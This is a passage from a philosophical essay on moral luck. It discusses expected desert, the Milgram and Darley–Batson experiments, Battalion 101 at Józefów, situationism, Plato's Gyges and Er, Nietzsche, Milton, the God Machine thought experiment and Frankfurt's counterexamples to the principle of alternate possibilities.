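The calculation also needs some chance that the person will act well and some chance that they will act badly. If earlier events determine what people do, it is natural to say that only one outcome ever has any chance of happening. In Swenson's example, a person is certain to tell a lie that earns 5 units of blame, so their expected desert is −5. To bring it back to zero, we would have to say that the liar deserves no blame. By the same reasoning, someone who is certain to act well deserves no praise, so if every choice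 were certain in advance, nobody would deserve anything.

Some philosophers think there can be chances between 0% and 100% even if determinism is true. We say that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, although we might be able to predict the result from a complete description of the toss. Similarly, facts about Alice's psychology and surroundings might give her a 90% chance of rescuing the child, even if the whole history of the universe guaranteed that she would. A compatibilist could then try to use Swenson's calculation.

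Swenson doubts this would reassure anyone. He compares Abe with Ben, who has heard about the same $10,000 and would very likely shoot, but a truck blocks his view just before he decides. Suppose God had determined that Abe would choose to kill. If Abe complained that this put him in a worse position than Ben, it would hardly comfort him to hear that, judging by his psychology alone, he had a good chance of refusing. This seems right, so the proposal works best for people who think free choices are not determined.

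For those people, Swenson's view has an advantage over Zimmerman's because it depends only on the chances that Alice had when she saw the child, not on what anyone would have done in situations they never faced.

### An even bet that nobody chose

Even if Alice and Claire had the same expected desert, Alice ends up deserving 10 units more. Someone who accepts the corollary of the control principle will not be satisfied, because the difference is explained only partly by Alice's choice and partly by the child's being on her part of the river. Swenson thinks this difference would matter only if the rules for assigning desert had given one of them better prospects, and the rules did not.

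In *Moral luck and the unfairness of morality*, Hartman (2018) replies that the situation is still unfair because people do not choose how much moral risk to run. Unlike a drunk driver, who chooses to take a risk, Alice did not choose to come across a drowning child. Hartman also doubts that praise and blame come in precise enough amounts for the calculation to balance.

Swenson rejects the reply that Alice ran no risk because it was up to her whether to rescue the child. He says he would consider it extremely risky to accept a bet under which he would be tortured if he ever chose badly, even though the choices would be his own. But this strengthens Hartman's objection. A cautious person could sensibly refuse a bet with a 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of losing £90, even though it is fair on average. Swenson considers adjusting the amounts to people's attitudes to risk, but finds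 it strange that what people deserve should depend on how cautious they are.

The calculation also assumes that praise and blame cancel out. In George R. R. Martin's novel *A Clash of Kings*, a lord gives a smuggler land and a knighthood for his bravery, but also has the man's fingers shortened for his years of smuggling. If the lord is right to treat praise and blame separately, Alice's prospects differed from Claire's. Before making her choice, Alice could expect 9 units of praise and 9 of blame on average, while Claire could expect none of either.

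### A score of zero

If Swenson is right, Claire's luck was neither good nor bad overall, because the 90% chance she missed of earning a little praise balances the 10% chance she missed of earning a lot of blame. Most people in her position would have gained from meeting the child, so she may reasonably feel that she missed out, like Smith's general. But she cannot claim the praise, because she might have been the one in ten who walked on.

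Claire's good character does not affect her score. A cruel Claire who would have watched the child drown also scores zero if she never meets him. Similarly, Judge Bell, whom nobody ever tried to bribe, earns neither credit nor blame for bribery, whether honest or corrupt. Judge Ames earns some praise for refusing a bribe, and Judge Cole earns some blame for accepting one. This fits Smith's remark that we owe the untested man nothing, and it is compatible with Hume's view that an honest Bell is a better person than a corrupt one.

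Zero is the right score only if the person has made no relevant choice. Swenson gives Ben zero because the truck arrived before he decided whether to shoot. But if Ben had already accepted the job and gone out with a gun to look for his victim, he had made several bad choices, and he is still to blame for those.

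## Ordinary people in obedience experiments and a police battalion

Swenson stipulates that the walker Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing a drowning child. Nobody knows the odds for most real people, since few of them ever face a serious opportunity to do wrong. In the 1960s psychologists began to stage such opportunities in laboratories, and historians have since reconstructed what the ordinary men of one police battalion did when they faced a far worse situation in wartime.

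### Milgram's first experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported an experiment on 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. They had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University and received $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room.

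The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. After each wrong answer, he had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent. Whenever the teacher objected, the experimenter went through four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

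Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2% of people would go to the end. In *The Perils of Obedience*, he recalled that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to do so. When the experiment was run, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went to the end, at 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, so the 14 who refused to continue had each pressed at least 20 switches first.

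Few of the men seemed to enjoy giving the shocks. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some told the experimenter that the study was stupid and senseless but carried on anyway. Milgram concluded that they were often acting against their own values, although they would have lost nothing by disobeying. He thought the set-up helped to explain this, because the men trusted Yale, the research seemed worthwhile, the learner had apparently volunteered too, and they had only minutes to think.

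### How the rate moved

Milgram eventually ran 23 versions of the experiment, most of them with 40 participants and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants had done so. The rate varied enormously between versions:

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
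| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Learner pounds on the wall (the first experiment) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Participants are women, and the learner cries out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Participants are men, and the learner cries out | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
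| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 | 3% |

Haslam and his colleagues coded the versions of Milgram's experiment for 14 features and found that eight affected obedience, including the learner's closeness, the experimenter's presence and the example of other people refusing. The prestige of the setting, which Milgram had tested by moving one version to a dingy office in Bridgeport, was not among the eight.

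The 65% obedience rate also depended partly on choices Milgram made before the first official experiment. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes how he replaced the label "LETHAL" with "XXX" and dropped a pledge to obey that sounded too much like the Nazis. When participants could neither see nor hear the learner, nearly everyone obeyed. That would have made it impossible to compare people, so he added the sound of the learner pounding on the wall. Different choices would have produced a different figure, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of people are obedient without saying to whom and in what conditions.

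### Partial replications

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating the whole procedure. Jerry Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped every session just after 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He chose this point because 79% of the people who went past it in Milgram's experiments continued to the end. After screening out people whom the stress might harm, Burger found that 28 of 40 participants (70%) were ready to go on, compared with 33 of 40 (83%) at the same point in a similar version of Milgram's experiment. In a second group, 63% were ready to continue even after watching another "teacher" refuse. One dissenter evidently has much less influence than the two in Milgram's version, or influences people only later, when the learner is in more distress.

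Dariusz Doliński and colleagues tested 80 people in Poland with a shock generator that had only ten levels, and 90% pressed the last one. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman, but so few refused overall that the difference may be due to chance. Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*, explains that the psychologists treated the tenth level as a point of no return, as Burger had.

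Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that Milgram's results depended on something specific to American men in 1961, though neither shows how many people today would go to 450 volts.

### Whether the participants believed it

If the teachers guessed that the shocks were fake, they did nothing very wrong, and the experiments show little about how people behave when tested. Milgram reported that 80.1% of them said afterwards that the shocks were definitely or probably real. But Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, quotes an obedient participant who reasoned that the experimenters would not risk trouble by seriously injuring anyone. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed that they were hurting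 the learner gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. In an earlier analysis of 91 recorded interviews, most of the obedient participants said they had gone on because they thought the learner was not really coming to harm (PsyPost, *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019).

In *True believers* (2024), Doris, Niemi and Machery reply that disbelief cannot easily explain how the participants behaved or what they said about it. People who know a shock is fake have no reason to tremble. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, the same writers add that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real.

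Both sides rely heavily on what people said afterwards, when those who had obeyed had an obvious motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Some probably did doubt it, but a teacher who thought the shocks were probably fake and pressed the switch anyway was still risking another man's safety, much as Arnold did when he drove home drunk. Only real confidence that the learner was safe would free him from blame.

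*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the most recent work on the archive, an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of how people obeyed in 136 recorded sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to follow five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. No fully obedient participant followed all the steps throughout. On average, they broke the rules in 48.4% of the sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which guaranteed another wrong answer. People who eventually refused had broken the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed. The gap may exist partly because only obedient people reached the later stages, when violations were common.

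These recordings fit poorly with the view in *Contesting the nature of conformity* that people who obey are "engaged followers" who believe in the cause. Someone devoted to research on memory would be unlikely to make the memory test impossible. Many of the obedient participants seem to have been trying to finish as fast as they could. The tapes cannot show why, and Kaposi and Sumeghy leave open whether the reason was stress, forgetfulness or a way of coping.

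### Seminarians in a hurry

Milgram's experimenter pressed people to do harm. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied a much milder pressure that might keep people from doing good. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and the others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger after two religious men have passed by. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

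Darley and Batson told some students that they had time to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. The proportions who offered any help were:

- 63% of those with time to spare (5 of 8)
- 45% of those who were just on time (10 of 22)
- 10% of those who were late (1 of 10)

Of the students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson did not find this difference statistically significant, but with only 40 students they could easily have missed a real effect. The groups are also too small for the exact percentages for hurry to mean much, though the difference between the first and the last is striking.

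A late student had promised to come and someone was waiting for him, so he was not simply choosing his own convenience over a sick man. Darley and Batson suggest that some of those who hurried past were conflicted rather than callous. That makes their failure easier to understand, but few people would think that arriving on time to give a talk mattered more than helping a man who might be seriously ill.

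### The battalion at Józefów

The victim in both experiments was an actor, but the historian Christopher Browning studied men who killed real people in *Ordinary Men* (1992), his history of the German Reserve Police Battalion 101. Most of the battalion's roughly 500 men came from Hamburg, and many were middle-aged workers whom the army considered too old to be useful. They had grown up before the Nazis took power, and few had any experience of killing. Browning relied mainly on statements 210 of them gave to prosecutors in the 1960s.

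On 13 July 1942 the battalion surrounded the Polish village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to send the men of working age to a camp and have everyone else shot. With tears in his eyes, he made his policemen an unusual offer. Any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step forward, and he would give them other duties.

One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp protected the man, and ten or twelve others followed. A lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, had already refused the night before to take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and Trapp had given him a different assignment. The rest of the battalion cleared the village, and that day its firing squads killed about 1,500 people in the nearby woods. More men dropped out once the shooting began, by asking to be relieved or by hiding. Browning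 estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the squads avoided or stopped shooting.

Fear of punishment does not explain this. Trapp had made the offer publicly, and Browning knew of no case in which a German had suffered severely for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He puts more weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left an ugly job to his comrades and seemed to reproach them, and most of those who did so said they were too weak for it, not that it was wrong. Browning discusses Milgram at length but thinks pressure from comrades mattered more here than the authority of Trapp, whose own orders visibly distressed him. He ends by asking "what group of men cannot" become killers if these men could.

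Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used much of the same testimony to reach a different conclusion. He argued that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" hatred of Jews, and that the men killed because they thought it right. As evidence, he cited their needless cruelty and the photographs they took as souvenirs. He also cited Trapp's offer, since men who are free to refuse and don't are presumably willing. Goldhagen discounted what the men said in their own defence unless other evidence supported it.

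That is a sensible precaution with accused murderers, but Browning replies that it removes most of the evidence that could count against Goldhagen's theory. He adds that the battalion also shot non-Jewish Polish civilians, and that its few men from Luxembourg seem to have behaved much like the Germans, although little is known about them. Browning's own explanation is incomplete, because conformity can explain why a man does what his comrades do, but not why so many of them were ready to do it to Jews. Years of propaganda had surely made the order easier to accept, even for men who would never have thought of it themselves.

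The dispute affects how we judge Nagel's emigrant, who left Germany in 1930. If Goldhagen is right, he probably had a murderous hatred even after leaving, and we can think badly of him for that. If Browning is right, his worst trait may have been an ordinary reluctance to stand apart from a group.

### Missing virtues and mixed characters

In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris, one of the defenders of Milgram's results, argues from experiments like these that few people have virtues as Aristotle and his followers understand them. On their view, a virtue is a firm disposition, so a compassionate person should act compassionately in many kinds of situation, including difficult ones. But the experiments suggest that modest changes in a situation greatly alter what most people do. Doris concludes that most people have at most local traits, such as being honest about money among friends, which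 need not extend to anything else.

One reply is that Milgram's laboratory and the woods at Józefów were extreme tests, and a person can be kind without being kind enough to pass them. This defends a modest idea of virtue, but it doesn't cover the seminarians, whose test was ordinary. Another reply is that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. Doris can accept this, since it concedes his claim about most people.

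Christian Miller, in *Moral Character* (2013), agrees that most people lack the virtues but denies that they lack broad traits of character. He thinks they have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices. For example, someone may have a stable readiness to help that guilt strengthens and fear of embarrassment blocks, so they help on some days and not on others.

Milgram's variations fit Miller's description well. When people could choose the shocks themselves, only 1 in 40 went to the maximum, which is not what cruel people would do. When somebody else pressed the switch, only 3 in 40 refused to continue. If the two groups were alike, at least nine in ten people would have stopped before the maximum when choosing the shocks but continued to the end when assisting. The samples are small, and assisting is not quite as bad as pressing the switch oneself. Still, the great majority seem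 to have been neither firmly humane nor cruel.

This does not show whether people have Miller's broad mixed traits or Doris's local ones. Psychologists would have to follow the same people through many situations to find out, and Milgram tested each person once. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren repeated chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between one kind of honesty and another was only about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That favours Doris's view, though it is stronger evidence about children than about adults.

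Situations can also change the people in them. After Józefów, many of the policemen were shaken and angry and did not want to talk about it. Browning describes how killing became easier for them over the following months, until some volunteered to hunt for Jews hiding in the forests. Trapp's order may have revealed that most of his men would go along with a massacre rather than step out of line, but it could hardly have revealed an eagerness they did not yet have. Similarly, the emigrant may have had the weakness that would have led him to start collaborating, but not the other vices that the collaborator acquired by doing it.

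### Luck that nobody notices

In the usual examples of circumstantial luck, people can see what made the difference. The collaborator knew he was living under a dictatorship, and Judge Cole knew that someone had offered a bribe. Marcela Herdova and Stephen Kearns, in *Get Lucky* (2015), argue that situationism points to a distinct kind of circumstantial luck. Situationism, as they describe it, is roughly the claim that morally irrelevant features of our surroundings greatly influence what we do without our being aware of it. Since the situations we are in are often a matter of luck, whether we deserve praise or blame seems to be a matter of luck too.

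In a well-known experiment, Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) left a coin in the return slot of some public telephones. Of 16 people who found one, 14 then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who found nothing. Later attempts to repeat the result failed, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But if something so trivial did decide whether people helped, two callers could have the same chance to help, the same reasons to do so and perhaps the same character, yet one would have a better record because of a coin.

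Herdova and Kearns suggest that this luck may be more worrying than some better-known kinds. One reason to agree is that it weakens the usual defence of judging people by what they do. Hanna can say that the collaborator controlled his response to the situation, but a caller whose decision depends on a coin is responding to something that isn't a reason, and he cannot guard against an influence he does not know about.

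The defence still seems good enough for the cases in this section. Most of Milgram's participants were painfully aware of the reasons to stop, and the seminarians knew they were late. Some people refused in the same conditions, which suggests that an influence can make wrongdoing more likely without taking away the ability to refuse. But people may not all have had that ability to the same degree, so strong pressure may reduce a person's blame even where it does not remove it.

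### What a rate says about one person

Suppose Judge Bell, who was never offered a bribe, had grown up in New Haven and might have answered Milgram's advertisement. Someone who knows nothing else about Bell could reasonably estimate a 65% chance that Bell would have gone to 450 volts. But Bell's own chance could be different, because the same rate would result if 65% of people were certain to obey and the rest certain to refuse, or if everyone had a 65% chance of obeying. Testing each participant once cannot distinguish these possibilities. Swenson's calculation of expected desert requires the chance that a particular person will act well, which experiments of this kind do not provide.

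The rates are also specific to the test. Hartshorne and May's low correlations are a reason not to use obedience in a laboratory to predict what a judge would do with an envelope of cash, or to treat Bell's honesty in other matters as proof that Bell would have turned the envelope down.

### Humility without guilt

People tend to think such figures apply to somebody else. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students at Cornell University about a coming charity sale of daffodils. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy at least one flower, but 83% said they would buy one themselves. After the sale, 43% reported having bought one. In another experiment, people imagined receiving $5 for taking part and being asked to give some of it to charity. On average, they predicted that they would give $2.44 and that others would give $1.83.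 People who actually received the money gave $1.53.

In both cases, people's predictions about others were too generous, but much closer to the truth than their predictions about themselves. Epley and Dunning also found that when participants learned how little some others had given, they lowered their estimates for other people but hardly changed their estimates for themselves. Buying daffodils is very different from refusing to shoot a prisoner, but there is no obvious reason why people would predict their own conduct better when the situation is less familiar and the pressure greater. Someone who has never faced a serious test should therefore start by predicting their own conduct as they would predict a stranger's.

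This lesson concerns what people are entitled to believe. It does not show that the untested share the guilt of those who failed. That conclusion requires a further premise that no experiment can establish, such as Zimmerman's view that people are as blameworthy for what they would freely have done as for what they did. Whether 99% or 1% of people would have shot the villagers of Józefów, those who never went there shot nobody, and neither figure would be evidence for or against Zimmerman's premise.

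Humility does not excuse the people who failed, either. Most men in the battalion kept shooting, so the failure was common, but a common failure can still be terrible. Buchmann and the dozen who stepped forward had the same commander and comrades as the men who shot. Someone who suspects he would have stayed in line has reason to speak without contempt about those who did, but he can still say they committed murder.

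He can also act on the suspicion. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell from 63% to 10% when participants were joined by two people who refused, so it makes sense to choose companions who are willing to object. A judge who is unsure whether he would refuse a bribe can decline to meet litigants alone. That precaution could earn him some credit even if no one ever tried to bribe him, because it would be his own doing, unlike the absence of offers.

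## People without the power to do wrong

A judge who refuses to meet litigants alone has given up some of his power to take a bribe. An usher in the same court never had the power to sell a verdict, and nobody would praise her for not selling one. Kant listed inability first among the things that keep people's consciences clean by luck.

Some people are too weak to do much harm, even if they want to. Others are strong enough, but something would stop them if they tried. Writers from Plato to Nietzsche have discussed the first group, and the recent debate is mostly about the second.

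### Thersites and the tyrants

Near the end of Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells a story about how the gods judge the dead. The dead stand naked before their judges, so nobody can hide a bad soul behind good looks, wealth or rank. Every crime has left a scar on the soul. Punishment can cure some offenders, but the worst are incurable and hang in the underworld forever as a warning to new arrivals.

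Socrates says that most of the incurable are tyrants, kings and public men. Homer describes three rulers, Tantalus, Sisyphus and Tityus, suffering everlasting punishment. But nobody had described such a punishment for Thersites, the soldier in the *Iliad* who insults the Greek commanders until Odysseus beats him. Socrates supposes that Thersites lacked the power to commit the worst crimes (he "had not a free hand", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Socrates gives him no credit for this, and says only that he was happier than those who had the power.

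If wrong actions damage the soul, Thersites's lack of power spared him more than punishment, because a man with a tyrant's appetites but no army dies with a less damaged soul than he would have had as a king. The policemen of Battalion 101 found killing easier the more they did it, which is some evidence that wrong actions do this damage. Zimmerman would say that Thersites is still as blameworthy as a tyrant if he would have acted like one given the power. Socrates's judges, however, consider only what a soul has become through the life the person actually lived.

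Socrates says that few people have had great power and stayed just, and he calls doing so "a hard thing, and greatly to be praised". His example is Aristeides, an Athenian statesman who decided how much each allied city should pay towards the war against Persia. Plutarch reports that Aristeides died too poor to pay for his own funeral. Crisp's suggestion that harder choices earn more credit is therefore at least as old as Plato. But Socrates also thinks that people can be good without power. He says that the soul most likely to reach the Islands of the Blessed is that of a philosopher who minded his own business.

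### The shepherd's ring

A cynic could reply that private citizens are just only because they lack the power to do wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates that people practise justice unwillingly for this reason, hoping to hear him refute the claim.

To support this, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that turning it makes him invisible. The shepherd becomes one of the messengers to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would act the same way.

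The story is weak evidence for this prediction. Glaucon never says that the shepherd was just to begin with. The ring also gives the shepherd opportunities he never had in the fields, as well as protecting him from punishment, so even if he had been honest before, his crimes would not prove that only fear had kept him honest.

Socrates spends most of the *Republic* arguing that injustice is a disorder of the soul, so a person is better off being just with or without the ring of Gyges. That is a reason not to use the ring, but it does not show how many people would resist. Cicero, in *On Duties* (44 BC), thought the ring was most useful as a question to ask oneself. Some philosophers had objected that no such ring could exist, but Cicero replied that this was irrelevant. He argued that if they would do whatever benefited them once they were sure of not being caught, they were admitting to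 being criminals, and if they would not, they were admitting that some things are wrong in themselves.

### The soul from the orderly city

The *Republic* ends with another story, in which someone gains the freedom to do wrong. Er, a soldier who comes back to life twelve days after dying in battle, reports that he saw souls choosing their next lives. The soul with the first choice had just come from heaven. In its previous life it had belonged to a man who lived in an orderly city and was virtuous "by habit, without philosophy". It immediately chose the greatest tyranny on offer, and only afterwards noticed that this life included eating its own children. It then blamed luck, the gods and everything except itself.

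The man's good conduct was real, and Plato has him rewarded for it in heaven. But his choice of tyranny shows how much that conduct depended on the city. Its laws and customs had made decent behaviour the obvious thing to do, so he had never needed to understand what was wrong with tyranny, and he had no reason of his own to refuse it when nothing around him ruled it out.

Aristotle thought that all virtues of character begin as habits, so habit itself was probably not the problem. Er adds that many of the souls who chose badly had come from heaven and never experienced suffering, while most of those who had been punished underground chose more carefully. So for Plato, understanding and hardship both help protect people who are suddenly given power, and this man had neither.

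### Cromwell in the churchyard

Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard* (1751), from which Nagel quoted a line, is about villagers who never had momentous choices to make. Gray imagines that one grave may hold a Milton who never wrote and another a Cromwell "guiltless of his country's blood". He says that poverty kept the villagers from greatness but also limited their crimes, because it stopped them from trying to "wade through slaughter to a throne".

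Gray calls this Cromwell "guiltless" but does not say that he was good. He does not praise the man for never fighting a civil war, just as he does not praise the silent Milton for poems he never wrote. This seems right, because it would be odd to credit the villagers for not committing crimes that poverty prevented without also blaming them for the poems they did not write.

But few people are powerless over everyone. Gray also mentions a villager who stood up to "the little tyrant of his fields", so even a small village had someone who could bully others and someone who could resist. Thersites could have been cruel to a servant or a prisoner. How people treat those weaker than themselves is their own doing, and it is some evidence of their character. Still, the low correlations that Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren are a reason not to conclude that a kind farmer would have made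 a kind king.

### Good for want of claws

Friedrich Nietzsche suspected that much of what people call goodness is only a lack of power to do wrong, like Thersites's. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–1885), Zarathustra says he has often laughed at weaklings who "thought themselves good because they had no claws". In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche writes that lambs naturally dislike birds of prey, but the weak go further and decide that whoever is least like a bird of prey must be good. They then call their inability to hit back goodness and their inability to take revenge forgiveness.

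Nietzsche thinks that presenting weakness as an achievement depends on a mistaken picture of the self, in which a neutral chooser behind every action could have been either strong or weak.

He is right that people cannot claim credit for a choice they never had, but the weak may still be sincere. When Allied troops freed the concentration camps in 1945, some prisoners killed guards who were now at their mercy, and others refused to. Those who refused could have taken revenge, so their restraint did not come from weakness. Many of them may have been just as unwilling to take revenge a month earlier, when they had no power to do so.

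The argument about the self also proves more than Nietzsche needs, because if a bird of prey is not free to behave like a lamb, we cannot praise a powerful man for his restraint any more than a weak one. Yet Zarathustra tells the powerful, "Of all evil I deem you capable," and says that is why he wants the good from them. Socrates praises Aristeides for much the same reason.

### Milton and the licensers

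John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644) against an order of Parliament that required printers to get a licence before they published a book. One defence of the order was that bad books corrupt people. Milton answered that he could not praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue" that never goes out to meet its adversary. He argued that people become pure through trial, which requires something to struggle against. In his account, God put a tempting object in front of Adam and left him free to take it. Adam would have earned merit by leaving it alone, whereas without that freedom he would have been like a puppet.

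Milton argues that people deserve no praise for good behaviour that somebody else forced on them, and that force does not improve them. A greedy man who loses all his treasure still has his greed, he says, and no discipline can make young people chaste if they were not chaste already. Both arguments count against giving someone credit just because a censor kept bad books away from them.

Neither shows that untested virtue is worthless. A nun who has thought hard about what she is giving up may have better reasons for her life than most people outside the convent have for theirs. Milton's complaint applies to her only if she avoids wrongdoing because the convent wall prevents it.

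### The God Machine

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2016) imagine a God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. If someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided to, the machine changes the person's mind or makes them forget the idea. People remain free to steal small sums or cheat on their taxes, and can learn from those mistakes.

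Persson and Savulescu distinguish the machine from moral enhancement, which would strengthen motives such as sympathy, and they don't claim that the machine would make anyone a better person. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Jonathan Pugh makes the related point that someone who is merely unable to act on immoral motives may still have them, like Milton's greedy man. The argument for the machine is that it protects potential victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes an earlier paper in which Savulescu and Persson wrote that any loss of freedom would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". In a later reply, *Enharrisment*, they repeat that the machine undermines freedom but that freedom has to be weighed against other values, such as well-being.

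John Harris, their most persistent critic, thinks the machine would destroy something essential to morality. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) he argued that upbringing, education and better thinking in general are the only reliable ways to improve people morally. He also holds that only people who are free to fall can be virtuous. The phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Pugh notes that Harris thinks autonomy also requires this freedom, and that the two claims seem compatible.

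The claims about autonomy and virtue still need separate answers. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, gives several examples of people who lose a freedom without noticing. In one, officials secretly cancel a man's passport. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case she needs it, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. Harris thinks both have suffered a loss even if the man never travels and the woman never reaches for the pills. Robert Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion in *Better living through chemistry*, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree whenever they live under someone else's power, even if that power is never used against them. On this view, whoever controls the machine dominates even the people it never corrects.

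These are good reasons to think that the machine would leave people less free, but not that they would deserve less credit for what they do. Suppose the man with the cancelled passport turns down a job abroad to look after his sick father. He could not have gone, but he didn't know that, and his father has as much reason to be grateful as if the passport had been valid.

Persson and Savulescu go too far in the other direction when they say that a man who stays in a room, not knowing that the door is locked, stays freely because he reasons exactly as he would if it were open. John Locke, who invented the example in the seventeenth century, more accurately said that the man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave.

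Harris himself writes that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than "simply happening to do no evil." This is a good standard for deserving credit. But people can meet it while the God Machine is running, as long as it has no cause to interfere with them.

### Jones and Black

Harris could insist that a person who had no alternative did not make a real choice. Many philosophers have accepted the principle behind this reply, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false.

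Harry Frankfurt first considers a man called Jones, who decides to do something before someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone. In another, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts only for the reasons he already had. Frankfurt does not hold Jones responsible for the action in the first version, though Jones may be responsible for his earlier decision. In the second, Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

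A critic might still object that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits to see what Jones will decide. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would make him perform it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

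Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to withhold any praise he would normally get. His lack of alternatives "played no role at all in leading him to act as he did". Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt proposes a narrower principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

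Critics have focused on Black's need for some warning of what Jones will decide. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches when he is about to decide the wrong way. According to what *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom response, Jones then had an alternative, because he could have twitched. But the ability to twitch hardly seems to be what makes Jones praiseworthy.

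Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a more serious problem. If the presence or absence of a twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, his decision is settled before he makes it, and people who think free choices cannot be settled in advance will deny that he is responsible. If it guarantees nothing, Jones might still decide the other way without warning, so Black has not removed the alternative. Philosophers still disagree about whether any version of the example avoids this dilemma. If none does, Frankfurt has not refuted the principle. But the dilemma gives no reason to think that Jones loses credit because Black stands by and does nothing.

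### People who could not hurt a fly

Black would have stopped Jones from outside, but sometimes a person's own character rules out doing wrong. Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that this need not reduce the person's credit. On her view, blame requires that the person could have done otherwise, but praise does not. She points out that we say "He couldn't hurt a fly" to praise someone, not to explain why he deserves no praise. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *Wolf's "Asymmetrical Freedom"* (2021), she writes that when a friend gives you a present and says "I couldn't resist", this shows a strong friendship rather than a weak will.

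Wolf's reason is that responsibility depends on being able to do the right thing for the right reasons. When someone does wrong, it is fair to ask whether she was able to follow the good reasons she ignored. Someone who does right has already followed good reasons, so Wolf requires only that she could have done otherwise if there had been good reason to.

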